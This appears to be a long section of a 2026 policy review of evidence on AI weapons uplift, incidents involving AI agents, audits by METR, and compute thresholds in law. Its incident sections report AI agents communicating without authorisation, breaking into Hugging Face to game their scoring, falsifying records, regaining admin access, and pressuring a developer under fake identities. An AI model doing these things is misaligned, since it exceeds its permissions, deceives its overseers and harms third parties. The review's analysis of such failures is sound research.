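*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, points to a second cause. It examined one core task that began with choosing the right components and method, which participants could do entirely at a computer. Sixty of the 77 people with models got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis credited 56 with the right choice. The notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong components, and then used those. Only 29 used the right components and the right method in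 their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), compared with 21 per cent (12 of 56) on the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 2026 models also cope better with badly written questions. The trial therefore probably understates how much current models would help, but only a new trial can show by how much. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more able than the rest, in which case better advice would help the others less than one would expect from the 41 per cent.

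In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that laboratory inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. More than half of the novices without models did learn cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder. But only about one in 17 participants, with or without a model, completed all the core tasks, so basic skills were evidently not enough to complete the whole sequence.

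### Novices at a computer

Models helped a great deal on tasks that involve no physical work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from outside the sciences answered the written questions, alternately with and without models. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, typically did one longer computing task each. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure, given as "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

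On the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5 per cent with the internet alone and 28 per cent with models, while experts without models scored 22 per cent. The comparison probably overstates the novices' ability relative to the experts', because the novices had ample time and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 33 per cent and the novices with models scored 25 per cent. Models alone scored 49 per cent on that test, about twice as much as the novices using them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models.

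Models made no clear difference on one long design exercise, where novices scored 53 per cent with them and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks came from help with finding and sorting information. Safeguards did little to prevent this help, since about 90 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

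### Written attack plans

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model for Amazon. They asked 527 people with little or no relevant education to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only the internet, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

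Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones improved the least. Yet experts judged the model's instruction at least as good as an expert's in 19 per cent of the biological plans and 69 per cent of the chemical ones. A model can evidently explain a subject at expert level without making a non-expert's plan materially better. Amazon changed the model's training and filters before release, and a repeat of the tests no longer found material uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so their chances of success are the graders' estimates.

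People with more training may gain more from AI models, or at least gain something more dangerous. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how useful its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview was for developing a catastrophic weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate trial, people with doctorates in biology tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Specialists, though, could consistently construct largely feasible ones. This fits the view that models mainly speed up people who are already capable. But the ratings had no comparison group, and Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, which makes it look larger than a comparison with today's freely available tools would.

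### Why the trials disagree

The table includes an older trial by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues describe.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Laboratory work | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly mid-2025 | Questions and computing tasks | Odds of success about four times higher |
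| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Unreleased Amazon model | Attack plans | Material uplift for one weapon type in four |

The largest disagreement is between the laboratory trial and the computer-based trial, and the model generation can't explain it. Participants in both had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the last arrived partway through the computer-based trial, so the training compute was much the same. The computer-based trial found roughly a fourfold effect on the odds of success, while the laboratory trial detected no effect. The most likely reason is the difference in tasks. A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question, but has to carry out its laboratory instructions by hand and notice when they are wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same contrast between digital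 analysis and physical execution.

Trials also differ in their standard of proof. Gupta and colleagues would have recorded no material uplift for a model that greatly improved new plans but did little for existing ones. Sample size matters too, and most samples were tiny until recently. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind, with groups of 8 to 10 people.

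### Models tested alone

Testing a model without people is much cheaper, so developers do it for each new release. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* records that Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, scored 48 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the 22 per cent that experts scored in the novice trial. Claude Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's tests that those tests could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. But it did worse than two older Claude models on one biosecurity test, so dangerous skills don't always improve together, even across one company's models.

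Models scored high on tests well before anyone demonstrated a benefit in the laboratory. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists, but they did no better at the core tasks. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a review of the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and real-world risk.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks such as developing exploits, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the newer model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the tests reported.

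Release order alone does not explain this ranking, because Mythos Preview came out before Opus 4.8 and still did better. Outsiders believe the Mythos models took more training compute than the Opus models, but they cannot confirm this because Anthropic has not published training compute for individual models. If they are right, the ranking supports the claim that scale adds dangerous skill among one developer's models.

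A good score on a cyber test may also not carry over to a real network. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study of 40 penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI coding agent running a DeepSeek model. Working alone with the same target and budget, the agent failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, so penetrating that network still took a person, at least with this model.

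### Developers' judgements of weapons risk

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

Anthropic has become more confident that its models reach the lower threshold. In 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help such people. It still found it hard to be confident either way about Mythos Preview. By September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training produce a known weapon, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, treats that model as reaching the lower threshold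 too.

These judgements go further than the controlled trials, none of which has shown that a model's help enabled novices to complete the physical work. Anthropic relies on expert ratings, written protocols and automated tests. That is a defensible way to decide on safeguards, since wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than restricting a harmless one. But it does not measure how much more harm people could do with a model's help.

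Anthropic has so far placed every model below the higher threshold, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. But it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold, which originally covered significant help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. In its report on Mythos Preview, it conceded that on a very literal reading many models already gave such help, and said it would probably revise the text.

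Under the new version, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Anthropic calls this a clarification and explained its reasons in advance. Under the old wording, though, its statement about Mythos 5 would be difficult to reconcile with a verdict of "below the threshold". In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments.

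Some Claude models that Anthropic considers able to help a novice towards a known weapon may fall below California's legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The company treats several Claude models as reaching its lower weapons threshold, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, though he did not specify which.

### Harms that need little compute

A model far below any compute threshold may be enough to cause some kinds of harm. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed test scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the number of parameters a model needed to score 35 per cent across six standard tests fell about tenfold within a year. Puri then estimated how much text, audio and imagery past campaigns of disinformation, fraud and impersonation would each require, and measured the computing power needed to generate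 it with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten older Nvidia chips, bought second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for every one of them. Puri also measured ordinary work such as protein prediction and call transcription, which took more computing power than the campaigns. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate business and research.

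These figures concern the compute needed to run a model, whereas legal thresholds count the compute used to train it. The conclusion still holds for training, since a dense model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold. Puri concedes it is not fully proven that such models are good enough, and this is the weaker part of the argument. The best evidence is a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Puri cites. They did vary model size, and found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. Extra scale therefore seems to add little for this kind of misuse.

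Fraud and propaganda are serious, but much less so than mass-casualty weapons. Specialised scientific models are the more worrying exception, because they are small and cover dangerous subjects. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that a drug-design model, when set to design toxic molecules instead, once proposed 40,000 of them in six hours. Making a molecule is far harder than proposing one, however, and the same article reports that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

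Executive Order 14110's separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it would not have covered a drug-design model of any size trained on other chemical data. General models are also taking over some of the work of specialized models. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to come close to leading experts in a test of designing biological sequences and predicting how they function. The order would have applied its higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP to a general model, however good it became at biology, because biological sequences are not the main part of such a model's training data.

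## Incidents and outside audits of real systems

In July 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and data. The agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools, were running on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each involve exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways to communicate and get online before the attack. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

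### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent used the board.

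The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly inferred that the scoring software would also check whether they had used the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

A flawed score caused this failure of control, which resembles the loophole problem in the traffic simulation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training then reinforced the cheating. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during a contributing run. Behaviour therefore worsened as reinforcement learning continued, though OpenAI says only that the reinforced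 cheating may have contributed to the incident.

Impossible tasks made the incident worse. Before it, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. The agents most involved also reasoned for an exceptionally long time, which uses inference compute rather than training compute.

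OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the main model, which it built for internal research. It describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part but played a smaller role. Unlike Sol, the research model was trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. If "scale" includes training compute, this post-training explains the research model's larger role better than compute does, though the number of agents running on each model may also have contributed.

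A related attack on OpenAI's own systems involved another model. It came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which has Epoch AI's highest compute estimate, but had different post-training. On 19 July, agents running this model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. All three models were at or near the frontier, so the incident can't show whether smaller models would have behaved better under the same conditions.

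The agents ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test, using ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer would see such behaviour. But developers do run their newest models internally with fewer safeguards, and the incident did damage Hugging Face.

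OpenAI had software that could monitor the models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company calculates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. People also missed earlier signs. One team saw agents using a message board in late May, and on 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to it.

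### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI discovered a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and misuse filters off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the task, in ten of the runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

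In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its developer. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI said that its test design had enabled the incident "to some degree", but that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe, The Record reports. The models had not been told to stay off the internet, and AISI did not at first know when the agent understood that its actions were real, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes.

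AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, makes confusion a less convincing explanation. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

AISI gave seven models the same challenge, so its results allow a fairer comparison than the Hugging Face incident does. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. If the Mythos models took more training compute than Anthropic's Opus models, this result could be a sign that models get harder to control as training compute increases.

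But newer Claude models attacked less, which is evidence against a simple rise in attacks with training compute. They also said more often that they were being tested, though, and they may not have had more training compute than Mythos 5. There were also few runs. If AISI divided the 122 runs evenly, each model had about 17, and a model that behaved well in all 17 could still misbehave in up to about one run in six (at 95 per cent confidence).

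### Incidents that came to light late

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and it found the fourth incident in those.

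Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents but no others as serious. This is reassuring, though Claude was related to the models under review and could overlook the same problems they would.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If the outside estimate is right that the Opus 4 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, such failures also occur in models below California's threshold.

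How much these four incidents reveal about control depends on whether the models or the people who set up the tests were at fault. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises a critic who says Anthropic later retreated from this position. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing, because the configuration error explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there.

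In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" anthropomorphizes them and obscures important issues. In one case Moody describes, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated one of its administrators. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months without disclosing it, which raises a question about people's conduct as well as the agents'.

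These cases can't show how often large models fail, let alone whether they fail more often than small ones. Almost all of them arose in tests of hacking skill, which developers and governments run mainly on frontier models. They became public because a few large organisations searched their records and chose to publish what they found. Companies that don't search their records have no such cases to report, and nobody can search the records of open-weight models running on private machines.

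### Recorded misuse

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October 2026 reply, reprinted by Mowshowitz, that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". He cited a threat intelligence report that Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier. His statement is evidence that some people may already be trying to use a frontier model for this purpose, but it doesn't show that they had the skill or materials to succeed, or that the model would have helped them more than a weaker one.

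Counts of blocked attempts are also incomplete. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block use of its models for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so its records for that period may omit attempts that the filters should have caught.

A developer's threat reports can't show what share of all misuse involves frontier models, because the developer sees only its own service and not what people do with downloaded models. The amount of misuse a developer records also depends on how many users it has. If one user in a million is a criminal, a service with a billion users has a thousand criminals and a service with a million users has one, even if their models are equally dangerous. The most advanced models tend to belong to the largest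 services, so recorded misuse could rise with training compute for this reason alone.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside audits are the most direct evidence on whether people can check a frontier model. METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk. In October 2025, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited (METR, 2025). In early 2026, it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026).

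METR became more critical in May, when it examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

The next review concerned misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue goals its developer did not intend. In August, Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because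 Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Real audits support the auditing claim best through their reasoning. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, an auditor doesn't need to know whether it is inclined to. Once it can, the auditor has to establish how it would behave. That is much harder, and tests can get it wrong if the model recognises them. More capable models are therefore harder to clear, even if their inner workings are no more obscure.

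Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing from the review. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Secrecy, scale and immature methods

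According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team in October 2026, and had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. METR still could not publish everything it saw.

In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust because of commercial secrecy, not because of the size of any network.

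The evidence was inconclusive even for people who had seen it. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Publishing the evidence would let more people examine it, but might not settle the disagreement.

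A third explanation is that the methods are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. This would be a problem with small models too, though it matters less when a model can do little damage.

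All three obstacles affected the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, could redact non-public information, and limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could quote. The investigators still received about 1,300 transcripts with the reasoning intact, and reported that the redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated.

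The tampering and the volume of transcripts both made the audit harder. The volume came from running many agents for a long time, and the tampering came from the agents' abilities and incentives. Neither was a direct result of the models' parameter counts.

Voluntary access also puts pressure on auditors. Wijk and colleagues knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation, including an examination of whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

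Secrecy also varies between audits of companies of similar size. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies that develop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it points out, none of the four withheld anything important to its conclusions. All four train very large models, but this did not prevent METR from publicly explaining most of the basis for its conclusions. The terms of access and the commercial value of the evidence probably affect secrecy more than model size does.

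To separate the effect of scale from that of secrecy, an auditor would need equal access to a small and a large model from the same developer, and would need to know how much compute was used to train each. METR's reviews of Anthropic covered only models at or near the frontier, and Anthropic has not disclosed their training compute.

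## How compute thresholds in law have worked as risk filters

Few developers give outsiders as much access to their records as Anthropic gave METR, and no regulator could examine every model that closely, so regulators need a rule for choosing which models to examine. If training compute only has to provide that rule, as the screening reading holds, a threshold can fail in only two ways, by missing dangerous models or by catching too many harmless ones. The EU and three American states now have compute thresholds in law, and there is some early evidence on both kinds of error.

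### What the laws cover

In the EU, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the model's systemic-risk status by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

California's SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Those with large revenues must also publish a yearly safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce major risks (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks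 for later policy. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The table draws mainly on the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The table includes two proposals to use the lower European figure in the United States. One comes from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. The other is AB 1, a bill to amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) analysed AB 1 in *RTFB* the day after it was introduced.

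| Law or proposal | Status | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Developer can rebut the presumption of risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Strictest rules only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Enacted | 10^26 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 | As in California |
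| Great American AI Act | Draft federal bill | 10^26 | As in California |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10^25 | Only for companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | 10^25 | Would toughen SB 53's duties |

New York's law originally went further than California's by covering distilled models, though it also had a condition that training cost at least $100 million. The March amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. That made it easier to comply with both states' laws, but it reopened the gap that distillation creates.

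### Why use compute at all

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds for their practical advantages as well as for compute's link with risk. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a high threshold exempts developers with small budgets.

Outsiders can check the figure to some extent, because a large training run uses many chips. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 5,000 of them more than ten weeks. Newer chips are several times faster, but a company renting out thousands of them would still know how long a customer had used them, without seeing the customer's data or methods. The company would have more difficulty telling whether the customer had trained one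 large model or several small ones.

Heim and Koessler also think thresholds are hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a less capable and presumably less dangerous model. They regard better algorithms as gradual progress rather than evasion.

They conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger scrutiny but should generally not determine which safeguards a developer ends up with. A regulator could require precautions at first and let the developer drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They also think most other rules for AI should not depend on training compute.

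Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, explains how a compute threshold would work in practice. A regulator sets the threshold just above the compute used to train existing models, whose abilities are already known. The next generation crosses it and must be tested for dangerous skills. If the tests find none, the regulator raises the threshold and waits for the next generation. The procedure assumes that new dangers appear first in the largest training runs.

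### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to be useful. Better data, better training methods and extra computation at the time of use all improve a model's abilities without a matching increase in training compute. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. When Hooker wrote, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and no model in use exceeded the American threshold.

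Hooker's examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Falcon took only roughly five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, though less strongly, because the laws use compute rather than parameters. Both models are also well below 10^25 FLOP, so a legal threshold at that level would have treated them the same.

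Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. A filter doesn't need a stable or precise relationship with risk if a closer examination follows. This addresses the complaint that compute is crude, but a filter can still let a dangerous model through, because models below the threshold don't get that closer examination.

Some of Hooker's evidence concerns other harms. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, and Hooker notes that these trends appear far below either legal threshold. Defenders of thresholds can accept this. Transformer concedes that compute is a poor guide to racial bias or non-consensual sexual imagery, and says other rules should address them. The disagreement is about priorities, since Hooker thinks governments with few technical staff should justify watching for future dangers when models already in use are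 causing harm.

Hooker has the stronger case on evasion, warning that a poorly specified count of operations invites developers to manipulate it. Distillation is the clearest example. Heim and Koessler's argument that cutting compute also cuts a model's ability holds only when the method stays the same, and distillation changes the method.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, arguing that later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. Since the rise of reasoning training, the EU's decision to count all stages looks better.

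Hooker's prediction that fixed thresholds would go out of date has also held up well. Less than two and a half years after the essay, Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier-advancing models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler also expected thresholds to become outdated, but thought it might happen gradually. They recommended updating thresholds and adding other measures as the link between compute and risk weakened, so the disclosure is a reason to follow their advice.

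### False alarms

The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. They then forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
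| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

To get these figures, Kumar and Manning first projected the world's computing power for AI. They averaged growth rates from two sources, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, giving the lower rate three times the weight, which produces about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models, falling to 30 per cent in 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They acknowledge that the weighting is subjective, and the forecast predates much of the growth in reasoning training.

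Epoch AI separately projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If that number grew steadily, about 56 models would be added each year between 2027 and 2030, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. The two forecasts are not independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's data.

Neither forecast gives the number of models that the laws will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and might not count image generators as general-purpose models. But companies that modify a covered model could take on legal duties of their own. The database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the count of models above 10^25 is more likely too low than too high.

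A model above the threshold is a false alarm only if it is harmless, and nobody knows how many of these models will be. Some existing ones probably are. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold but scored 18 points below OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's capability index. As the frontier advances, though, a model can fall far behind it and still be dangerous. If a model in 2026 can help a novice make a known weapon, it will still be able to do so in 2028, when many others can too. The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. This objection is sound if the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, but weaker if it is meant to find every model with a particular dangerous ability.

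The harm from a false alarm depends on what the law then requires. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Growth from 30 models to 165 would add about 36 a year on average, with more in the later years. A regulator could handle 36 notifications with a small staff, but it could not give each model the kind of investigation that METR said might take weeks or months for a single incident. The forecast is therefore a reason for caution about attaching demanding duties to a low threshold, more than about the threshold itself.

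The EU can remove some false alarms through its rebuttal procedure, but someone has to assess each rebuttal. The American states instead apply their strictest rules only to companies above a revenue threshold. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. A company needs only one safety framework however many models it has, so the burden of that duty depends more on the number of large developers than on the number of models.

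### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

The best-known gap in SB 53 so far appears to have little to do with compute. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold is based on the harm done rather than the size of the model.

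The central concept in *California SB 53* (2025) is catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Under the law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face did real damage, but there are no reports that it injured anyone or cost anything close to a billion dollars.

Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It applies only outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Some of the agents did falsify records, so lawyers could argue about whether this clause applied, but they would be arguing about what the agents did and what that implied about risk.

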